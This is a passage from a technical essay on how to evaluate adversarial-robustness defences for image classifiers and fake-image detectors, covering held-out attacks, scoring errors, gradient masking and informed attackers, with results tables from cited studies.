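The remedy is to prepare both classes in the same way. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) corrects part of GenImage by compressing the fakes at a JPEG quality close to that of the real pictures. It also tests on a collection in which both classes are in raw format. The classes can still differ in subject matter, for instance if most of the real pictures show streets and most of the fakes show portraits. To reduce this difference, the paper includes collections whose fakes are generated from automatic descriptions of the real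 pictures. RAID attacks the real pictures as well as the fakes, so the presence of attack noise alone does not reveal a picture's class.

Photographs that appear in both the fine-tuning set and the test set can also raise the score. To measure this effect, the developer can run the held-out attack on photographs from the fine-tuning set and on new ones. If the defence scores clearly higher on the fine-tuning photographs, any overlap between the two sets has raised the reported score.

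### Choosing settings on the held-out attack

If a developer tries 20 settings on the held-out attack and reports the best score, part of the gain is luck. Suppose all 20 settings have a true accuracy of 40% and the developer measures each on 500 images. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the best of 20 independent measurements will be around 44% on average. In practice the gain from luck is usually smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same images. The rest of the gain is real but specific to the held-out attack, because the developer picked the setting that suits it. More test images would reduce the luck, but the choice of setting would still favour that attack.

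This problem is well known in domain generalisation, where a model is trained on data from several sources and tested on a source left out. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because any such rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. It recommends that researchers who choose settings on the test source label the results "oracle selection" and limit how often they consult that source.

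Several methods had seemed to improve accuracy considerably on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are linked to the labels differently in training and in the test. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of these gains disappeared when the test data played no part in choosing the settings.

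*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) shows how to measure the leak by choosing the settings twice, once on data like the training data and once on the test source, and comparing the two test scores. For an attack defence, if settings chosen on a validation attack give 41% on the held-out attack, and settings chosen on the held-out attack itself give 46%, up to five points of the second score come from choosing the settings on the test attack. The researchers also found that testing on several sources at once reduced the leak, because one group of settings seldom suits several sources by chance. Testing on several held-out attacks is therefore a useful precaution for a developer with attacks to spare, but it does not remove the leak.

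A defence with no training on attack images can have the same problem. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) leaves CLIP unchanged and corrects the features CLIP extracts from each incoming image. Two numbers in a formula set the strength of the correction. The researchers fitted them on PGD images at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255 from the Caltech256 collection. The main test uses the same attack at the same four sizes, and Caltech256 is one of its 12 collections. The researchers also chose the threshold for applying the correction after comparing results on the test collections.

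In this case the choices probably did little to inflate the result. Malik and colleagues publish scores for seven thresholds, and accuracy at 4/255 was between 60.6% and 61.3% for all of them. The choice mattered much only at 1/255, where scores ranged from 55.3% to 59.6%. They also tested two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, on nine collections that do not include Caltech256, and accuracy was between 56% and 61%. Publishing the scores for every setting is a good check for any defence, because readers can see whether the chosen setting is an exception.

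The stopping point, like other settings, should be chosen without using the held-out attack. Many training programs automatically save the version with the best test score. If that score is measured on the held-out attack, the developer has unintentionally used the attack to select the model. A separate validation family, as described earlier, avoids this. Keeping a record of every run on the held-out attack also helps.

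### Weak attacks and single distortion sizes

A badly configured attack makes a defence look better than it is. Eddoubi and colleagues varied only the step size of PGD, at a distortion size of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1). With steps of 0.01, the attack cut the AUC of detectors it had not targeted by 64.8% on average, compared with 57.6% for steps of 0.03 and 40.1% for steps of 0.05. A step of 0.05 is larger than the whole distortion size, so the attack jumps from one edge of the allowed range towards the other and cannot make fine adjustments. At 16/255, steps of 0.03 worked best, so reusing a step size chosen for a different distortion size can make the attack much weaker.

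Processing images after the attack can weaken it as well. At 16/255, attacks computed on the other six detectors cut the AUC of CLIP-based detector A by 86.5%. Saving the attacked images as medium-quality JPEGs reduced that drop to 45.2%, and shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again reduced it to 13.0%. If a test program resizes or compresses images without the developer noticing, the score partly measures that processing. When the real system also resizes its inputs, the attack should take the resizing into account.

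The ReACT-CLIP experiments show how much accuracy depends on the distortion size. This table gives average accuracy in per cent over 12 collections under ten-step PGD. TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP on attack images, while the other defences leave CLIP's parameters unchanged and intervene when an image arrives.

| Defence | Untouched | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
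| TeCoA | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Testing only at 1/255 makes SS-TPT and AOM look nearly as good as ReACT-CLIP, but at 16/255 they are more than 45 points behind it. SS-TPT is also ahead of Defend-CLIP at 1/255 but ten points behind it at 4/255.

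ReACT-CLIP's own row needs caution for a different reason. Its accuracy barely changes between 1/255 and 16/255, and Malik and colleagues report that it stays stable up to 32/255. Accuracy must eventually fall, because at 128/255 an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey, which no classifier can label. When accuracy doesn't fall as the distortion size grows, the attack may not be making full use of the distortion allowed. Here the attacker computed the images on CLIP without the correction, a limitation that the next section discusses.

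A larger distortion usually makes an attack easier for a detector to catch. The part of ReACT-CLIP that decides whether an image needs correcting recognised 93.2% of attacked images at a distortion of 1/255 and 100% at 16/255. The *NeuroTrace* detector was tested on attacks with distortions of up to 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, more than nine times the usual 8/255. The researchers describe this as a stress test, but it may well have made detection easier. A detector's held-out test should therefore include the smallest distortion that still fools the system it protects.

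Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size helps check the attack's strength. In the RAID experiments, noise cut the detectors' AUC by 10% to 16%, while the attack at its best step sizes cut it by 65% to 87%. An attack that does little more damage than noise is either not working properly or transfers too poorly to test the defence. The developer can adjust the number and size of the attack's steps on undefended models, separately for each distortion size, and then report the defence's accuracy at several distortion sizes.

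### Counting images the model already got wrong

An error in scoring can make a model look more accurate under attack than it is without one. Malik and colleagues found such an error in published tests of two defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, that correct CLIP's features. Both defences add random noise to several copies of the image, average the features of the copies and move the original features towards that average:

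$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + \alpha\,\big(f_{\text{average}}(x) - f(x)\big)$$

With α = 1 the corrected features equal the average, and a larger α moves them past it. The correction is meant to push features back to where they belong after an attack has moved them away.

The error arises with images that CLIP misclassifies even without an attack. PGD raises the loss for the correct label, even when the model already predicts a different one. If CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, PGD moves the features further away from "cat". The correction then reverses that movement, and if it is strong enough, it moves the features past their starting point and CLIP classifies the image as a cat. The attack has in effect given the defence information about the correct label, much as FGSM did in the label leaking described earlier.

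Suppose CLIP classifies 665 of 1,000 photographs correctly. After the attack and the correction, it still classifies 600 of those correctly, along with 200 of the 335 it originally got wrong. Counting all 800 gives a robust accuracy of 80%, well above the 66.5% that CLIP reaches with no attack. Only the 600 are evidence of robustness, so the figure to report is 60%.

These numbers are invented, but the real ones are similar. With a strong correction, Malik and colleagues measured accuracies of 73.5%, 81.9%, 80.6% and 85.3% at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255, all above CLIP's 66.5% on untouched images. At 16/255, where accuracy peaked, about two thirds of the images that CLIP had misclassified came out correct. A developer who chose α by this score would always pick the largest value available. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the effect was smaller: 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255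 and 0.5 at 16/255.

To confirm the cause, they applied the same correction to the misclassified images without attacking them first, and CLIP still misclassified almost all of them. So the correction does not repair CLIP's ordinary mistakes, and the gain depends on the attack.

Robust accuracy above the accuracy on untouched images is a clear sign of this error, as is a score that rises with the distortion size. But the error can occur without either sign, as it did in Defend-CLIP's inflated scores at its published settings. A more sensitive check is to count separately the images that the model classified wrongly before the attack and correctly after it.

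Malik and colleagues avoid the error by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passing the others through the defence unchanged. This rule may not be strict enough. In the table above, which follows it, AOM has 50.6% accuracy without an attack and 55.9% under attack at 1/255. The images that CLIP got wrong are the same in both tests, so the extra five points must come almost entirely from images that CLIP got right. AOM's correction causes errors on some of these when there is no attack to reverse, but AOM classifies them correctly when they are attacked.

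A stricter rule follows from the definition of robust accuracy. An attacker may always choose to change nothing, so a photograph should count as correct only if the defended model labels both versions correctly:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde y(x_i)=y_i\}\;\mathbf{1}\{\tilde y(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})=y_i\}$$

Here ỹ is the defended model's label, and x^adv is the attacked photograph. Under this rule robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on untouched images, so AOM could score at most 50.6%. The denominator should still be all n photographs. Dividing by the 665 that CLIP classified correctly would turn the hypothetical 60% into 90%, which isn't comparable with ordinary robust accuracies.

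### One attack is a sample of one

A test can avoid all these errors and still give a high score because the developer happened to withhold an easy attack. The results of Harraq and Aldwairi, who withheld each of seven talking-face generators in turn, give an idea of how much this matters. The seven AUCs have a mean of 0.754 and a standard deviation of 0.112. If the seven generators were independent draws from all the generators a detector might meet, a 95% interval for the average AUC would be

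$$0.754 \pm 2.45\times\frac{0.112}{\sqrt{7}} \;=\; 0.754 \pm 0.103$$

or about 0.65 to 0.86. The factor of 2.45 replaces the usual 1.96 because seven values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Papers often report a much smaller uncertainty, the variation between training runs with different random seeds. For six of the seven generators, the standard deviation across five seeds was between 0.008 and 0.013, and for Real3DPortrait it was 0.038. A developer who had withheld only SadTalker could have reported 0.863 ± 0.013, while one who had withheld only IP-LAP could have reported 0.567 ± 0.009. Each result would be accurate for the generator tested, but its second decimal place would be little use for predicting the score on another generator.

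The uncertainty for one new generator is larger than for the average, because generators differ so much from each other. The corresponding 95% range is

$$0.754 \pm 2.45\times 0.112\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{7}} \;=\; 0.754 \pm 0.29$$

which runs from 0.46 to beyond the maximum of 1. With seven results, then, one can say little more about the next generator than that detection could be anywhere from useless to perfect.

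Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Any two of the seven detectors share five of their six training generators, and all seven are tested on the same 18 celebrities, so the results are not independent. Some of the generators are also related. EchoMimic and IP-LAP, which had the lowest scores when withheld, both build the face from landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. Harraq and Aldwairi kept one in the training set when they withheld the other, and withholding both might have lowered the scores further. The makers of the collection also chose the seven generators rather than drawing them at random.

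If the spread stayed the same, a developer would need about 22 independent generators to narrow the interval for the average to ± 0.05. Few developers have that many, but those who hold out several families in turn can still calculate the interval from the differences between their scores. A developer with only one held-out attack can't calculate this interval and should present the score as a result for that attack alone.

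### Attacks that change what the image shows

A held-out score can also be too low, because robust accuracy is measured against the original label even when the attacked picture no longer shows that object. If an attack completely covers a cat, for example, a classifier that stops answering "cat" is marked wrong even though it hasn't made a mistake.

A distance limit alone does not stop an attack from visibly changing an image. A limit of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale lets an attacker give two neighbouring pixels the same value even if they differed by 0.6, which is enough to erase many outlines. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attacked images with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. The average SSIM was 0.85 at a limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, so they do not describe their attacks as imperceptible.

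How much this matters depends on the task. Distorting a fake image doesn't change its origin, so a detector that misses it at 32/255 is still wrong, although the error matters less in practice if the image is too damaged to deceive anyone. In object classification, by contrast, the distortion can leave an image with no correct label.

Measures such as SSIM can flag suspicious attacks, but they don't show whether a person could still name the object, so the best check is to ask people. On the Glitch attack mentioned earlier, human raters labelled only 80.2% of the images correctly, so a classifier with 75% accuracy on those images would be close to human performance. On an attack that barely affects people's accuracy, 75% would be far below human performance.

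The developer can lower the distortion size until people label the attacked images about as well as clean ones, or remove the images where the raters disagree with the original label. Whoever chooses the images has to do so before seeing the defence's answers, and every comparison model has to be tested on the same reduced set. Reviewing only the defence's failures and removing those that seem unfair would raise the score again.

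## Does a good held-out score mean the defence withstands an attacker who studies it?

A defence with a good held-out score may still fail against an attacker who studies it. The held-out test measures how well the defence works against an attack method that was not used in its fine-tuning. Such an attacker can tailor any method to the defence, including one that was used in fine-tuning.

### Unfamiliar methods and informed attackers

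Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers by what they know about a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier behind it. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters, and looks for images that fool both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developer trained the detector but has no copy, so trains a substitute and attacks that. The table calls the two extremes uninformed and informed:

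| | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar method** | Ordinary test set: a seen attack, computed as if the defence did not exist | A seen attack, redesigned to get past the defence |
| **Unfamiliar method** | Usual held-out test: a held-out attack, computed as if the defence did not exist | A held-out attack, redesigned to get past the defence |

Many of the held-out results in earlier sections involve an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Researchers tested an image restorer on DeepFool attacks computed on Inception v3 alone, and ReACT-CLIP's developers attacked CLIP without their correction. The ImageNet-UA attacks are harder to classify because they have full access to the model under test and follow its gradient, but nobody redesigned them for any particular defence.

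### What a fixed set of attack images leaves out

Suppose a detector D protects a classifier f and flags any image that scores above a threshold τ. To build a fixed test set, the developer computes attack images on f alone and counts how many of them D flags. An informed attacker looks for an image x′ that meets three conditions at once:

$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y, \qquad D(x') \le \tau$$

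The attack that produced the fixed set searched only for images that meet the first two conditions, so a detection rate of 99% means that its images rarely meet the third by accident. An image that meets all three may still exist close to every photograph. Adding a held-out attack to the set doesn't rule this out if the developer also computes that attack on f alone.

One of the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested shows how large the difference can be. It gives a classifier of handwritten digits an extra class for attacked images. After training on images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 98.5% of new ones computed on the undefended classifier. It also passed a mild held-out test, detecting attacks that aimed for a particular wrong digit after training on attacks that aimed for any wrong digit. But when Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the defended classifier, it succeeded every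 time, and the average L2 distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Even a test described as "white-box" may not show whether a detector or a purifier withstands an attacker who studies it. The term may mean only that the attacker had full access to the classifier.

### Masked gradients

Running an attack on the complete defence is better, but it can still give a false result. A defence can spoil the gradient that attacks follow without getting rid of the adversarial images, as can happen with single-step adversarial training. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, then 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 121 becomes 128, so raising a pixel from 118 by three raises its rounded value by 16. An attacker who looks for such jumps can use them.

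Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence causes it, and describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients:** an operation such as rounding has no useful gradient, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients:** the defence changes the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
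- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the defence puts the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

An informed attacker can often get round these obstacles, for instance by using a smooth approximation of the troublesome part or by averaging over the randomness. Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make a developer suspect masking:

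- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger distortion size doesn't make the attack more successful.

ReACT-CLIP showed the last of these signs, though probably because the attack ignored its correction.

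Masking can also occur unintentionally. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a strong form of it in fully differentiable models, with no step such as JPEG compression to break the gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it in a ResNet-20 that classifies images from ballot papers. At a distortion size of 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should be 0%. Under a momentum version of the iterative attack, it was still 16%. The researchers concluded that the attack had failed and worked on a better one.

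Even AutoAttack can overstate a defence's robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that combines predictions from several of its layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. AutoAttack at 8/255 left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced these figures to 54.0% and 34.6%, and attacks adapted to the defence reduced them to 10.9% and 13.6%. They used only 100 test images from each dataset, but sampling error can't explain drops of at least 34 points from the AutoAttack figures.

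Their own first report erred in the opposite direction: a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit allowed, which made the defence look weaker than it was. They now save the finished attack images and check them with a separate program, which is also a sensible precaution for any held-out test.

### How many defences failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and found that informed attackers could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets. Six of the ten were also much less effective against an uninformed attacker than their developers believed.

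Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. A defence that cleans the image before classification fell to 0% accuracy. This is a reason not to trust a restorer's score until someone has attacked the restorer and classifier together. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

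By 2020, nearly all developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they examined, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so the researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

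These counts don't estimate how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, picked published defences that each illustrated a different idea. But they chose the defences before knowing the results and reported all of them, so they did not select only the failures.

A held-out test would probably have missed many of these faults. An attack computed on the undefended model doesn't account for the defence, and a gradient attack on the full defence is hindered by the same masked gradients as the seen attacks. An attack that works without gradients has a better chance of finding the faults, so a developer with several candidates could hold out one that needs only the model's outputs, though some randomised defences hinder those attacks too.

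### The evaluation checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, includes a checklist of faults that had spoiled earlier evaluations. The items that matter most here are:

1. State a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works.
2. Attack the complete defence from input to output, and change the attack's loss function to suit it.
3. Report accuracy on untouched images. For a defence that rejects images, show how the threshold affects that accuracy.
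4. Check that many-step attacks beat single-step ones, that larger distortions do more damage, and that very large ones reduce accuracy to guessing.
5. Check that adaptive attacks do better than transfer attacks, gradient-free attacks and random noise, image by image as well as on average.
6. Double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't improve. If it does, it had not finished.
7. For a defence with random parts, average over the randomness.
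8. Publish the code, the trained model and the settings of every attack.

The checklist also warns against testing only with attacks used in training. A held-out test meets that requirement but none of the eight above. Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could still satisfy every item on the list, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of them.

They add that an attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the threat model the developer stated. If a developer claims robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, an elastic attack that defeats the classifier shows that the claim covers less than a user might need, but doesn't disprove it.

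### Two detectors tested with informed attackers

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested one detector design against uninformed and informed attackers. The detector uses a CLIP-style model to compare an image with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It computes 43 numbers from the pattern of similarities and from how that pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

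They trained the detector on PGD images alone and tested it on four other attacks, using three image datasets and three versions of the CLIP-style model. The AUC on the unseen attacks was between 0.901 and 0.998. In this test, the attacker had full access to the CLIP-style model but ignored the detector. In a separate test, they optimised the attacks against the detector as well. The table compares the two tests for one type of image encoder. Flow is an attack that warps the picture.

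| Attack | CIFAR-10, detector ignored | CIFAR-10, detector targeted | STL-10, detector ignored | STL-10, detector targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (seen) | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| Carlini-Wagner (unseen) | 0.904 | 0.786 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| Flow (unseen) | 0.966 | 0.769 | 0.923 | 0.841 |

When the attacker ignored the detector, changing from PGD to an unseen attack lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.09. Targeting the detector lowered AUC by 0.08 to 0.20, even for PGD, which the detector had been trained on. The labels "seen" and "unseen" apply to the columns where the attacker ignored the detector; in the test where the attacker targeted it, the detector may have been trained on a different attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of how their attack took the detector into account, so a more thorough attacker might lower the AUC further.

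In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) varied the attack method but kept the attacker informed about the defence throughout. Their defence leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, called the verifier. If the classifier labels a picture "cat", the detection score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to "cat". The training images are made with PGD to fool both networks and to resemble the target class in the classifier's internal activity, using stored patterns called signatures.

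Every attack in the test targeted both networks. "Missed" is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepted as clean, at a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: missed | SVHN: AUC | SVHN: missed | STL-10: AUC | STL-10: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (seen) | 0.791 | 57.2% | 0.808 | 56.9% | 0.799 | 51.3% |
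| APGD (unseen) | 0.791 | 57.5% | 0.807 | 56.8% | 0.799 | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD (unseen) | 0.792 | 57.1% | 0.812 | 56.0% | 0.799 | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner type, L2 (unseen) | 0.645 | 95.6% | 0.715 | 94.5% | 0.879 | 37.6% |

The gap between seen and unseen attacks is practically zero for the first two unseen attacks, but both belong to the same L-infinity family as the training attack, and one of them finishes with PGD. The L2 attack is a better test of an unfamiliar method. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 4.4% of that attack's images, slightly less than the share of clean images it flagged.

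The L2 attack was also stronger on small images. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, and the L2 attack had a limit of 3.0. On STL-10, whose original images have nine times as many pixels, the same change gives a distance of about 5.2, so the L2 limit was comparatively tight. This may be why the detector did better on STL-10 than on the other two datasets.

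The verifier's resistance to informed attackers came from training on attacks that targeted it. Without that training, its AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010, meaning it nearly always rated attacked images as more genuine than clean ones. The signatures mainly helped the verifier label clean images correctly. They were not the reason for its resistance, since a version without them had a higher AUC under PGD (0.832 compared with 0.791).

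Both studies include a simple detector that uses only the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.900 against PGD in the response-profile study, where the attacker ignored the detector, and 0.027 in the verifier study, where the attacker targeted it. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but a developer who saw only the 0.900 would have had no warning that the detector could fail against an attacker who targeted it.

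### Robust to informed attackers, weak on new attacks

Withstanding an attacker who studies the defence also doesn't guarantee a good held-out score. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as a defence that still holds up in adaptive tests but does not transfer across threat models. For example, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from earlier sections resisted PGD much better than it resisted the elastic attack.

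The most direct comparison comes from *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), a study of detectors that classify records of network traffic as harmless or malicious. Zaro had planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added held-out attack families only to check that the substitute was realistic. Results on the altered attacks and the held-out families differed so much that the study became about the difference.

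Zaro trained four detectors on six families of attack, such as password guessing and floods of requests. For the robustness score, he altered only features that an attacker could influence, such as the size and timing of packets, by an amount that would at most roughly double a typical one. Some of the attacks had direct access to the detector or used its scores. The score is the lowest detection rate under any of the attacks. For the other score, he withheld each family in turn, retrained the detectors and averaged the detection rates on the withheld families. All figures are percentages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over five runs:

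| Detector | Altered known attacks, lowest rate | Held-out families, average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 25.8 | 65.0 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | 71.8 |

(The differences come from unrounded rates.) For the first two detectors, which combine many decision trees, Zaro also ran an exact search. It showed that at least 99.8% of the attack records it tested could not escape detection through any permitted change, so a weak attack can't explain these detectors' high robustness. XGBoost still missed most of the traffic in four of the six held-out families.

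The results varied widely between families and runs. All four detectors caught every record of one held-out family, distributed request floods, probably because a similar family remained in the training data. The transformer detected 88.2% of held-out botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. On a second collection of traffic, three detectors showed differences of 16.5, 28.1 and 67.9 points.

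These are not image detectors, and a held-out family here is a new kind of malicious activity, more like a new deepfake generator than a new way of adjusting pixels. The size of the difference may therefore not carry over to images, but the explanation for it probably applies to them too. A small alteration leaves an attack close to the training examples, whereas a new family may not resemble any of them. Zaro recommends reporting the two scores separately.

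### Are real attackers informed?

Carlini and colleagues reject the zero-knowledge attacker as a basis for claims of robustness and call resistance to one a bare minimum, though a developer might argue that few real attackers study the defence, so the held-out test measures the risk that matters. They report that Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against it. Carlini and Wagner now regret not making that explicit and discourage others from citing their paper to support the zero-knowledge threat model. But Carlini and colleagues also accept that a defence's purpose should shape its evaluation, and that a spam filter whose attackers have no direct access needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system.

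Some attackers know nothing about the defence. For example, someone who posts a picture from a new image generator may never have heard of the detector that checks it. A detector that fails on such pictures is of little use, even if it withstands attackers who have studied it.

How much the informed attackers matter depends on their share of the attack images, q:

$$\text{detection rate} = (1-q)\,d_{\text{uninformed}} + q\,d_{\text{informed}}$$

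Suppose a detector catches 98.5% of images from uninformed attackers and none from informed ones, as with the handwritten digits. If 5% of the attack images come from informed attackers, it catches about 94% overall. If half come from informed attackers, it catches 49%. A held-out test can estimate only the detection rate for uninformed attackers, and the share of images from informed ones is unlikely to stay constant. Attackers whose images are caught have a reason to find out why, and one informed attacker can publish a tool that thousands of uninformed people then use.

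Keeping the defence secret is a weak way to keep q low. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows the method. The only secret should be something that is easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system, such as an encryption key. A detector's design meets neither condition very well.

Many attackers fall between the two extremes, because they can submit images and see which ones get through. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against adaptive attackers of several strengths, all without white-box access, to see whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker still work against a weaker one. This kind of test is probably the most realistic for a face check that allows repeated attempts. An operator can hinder such attackers by limiting attempts and giving no score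 or reason for a rejection. The developer of an ad blocker can't do this, because attackers can run their own copy.
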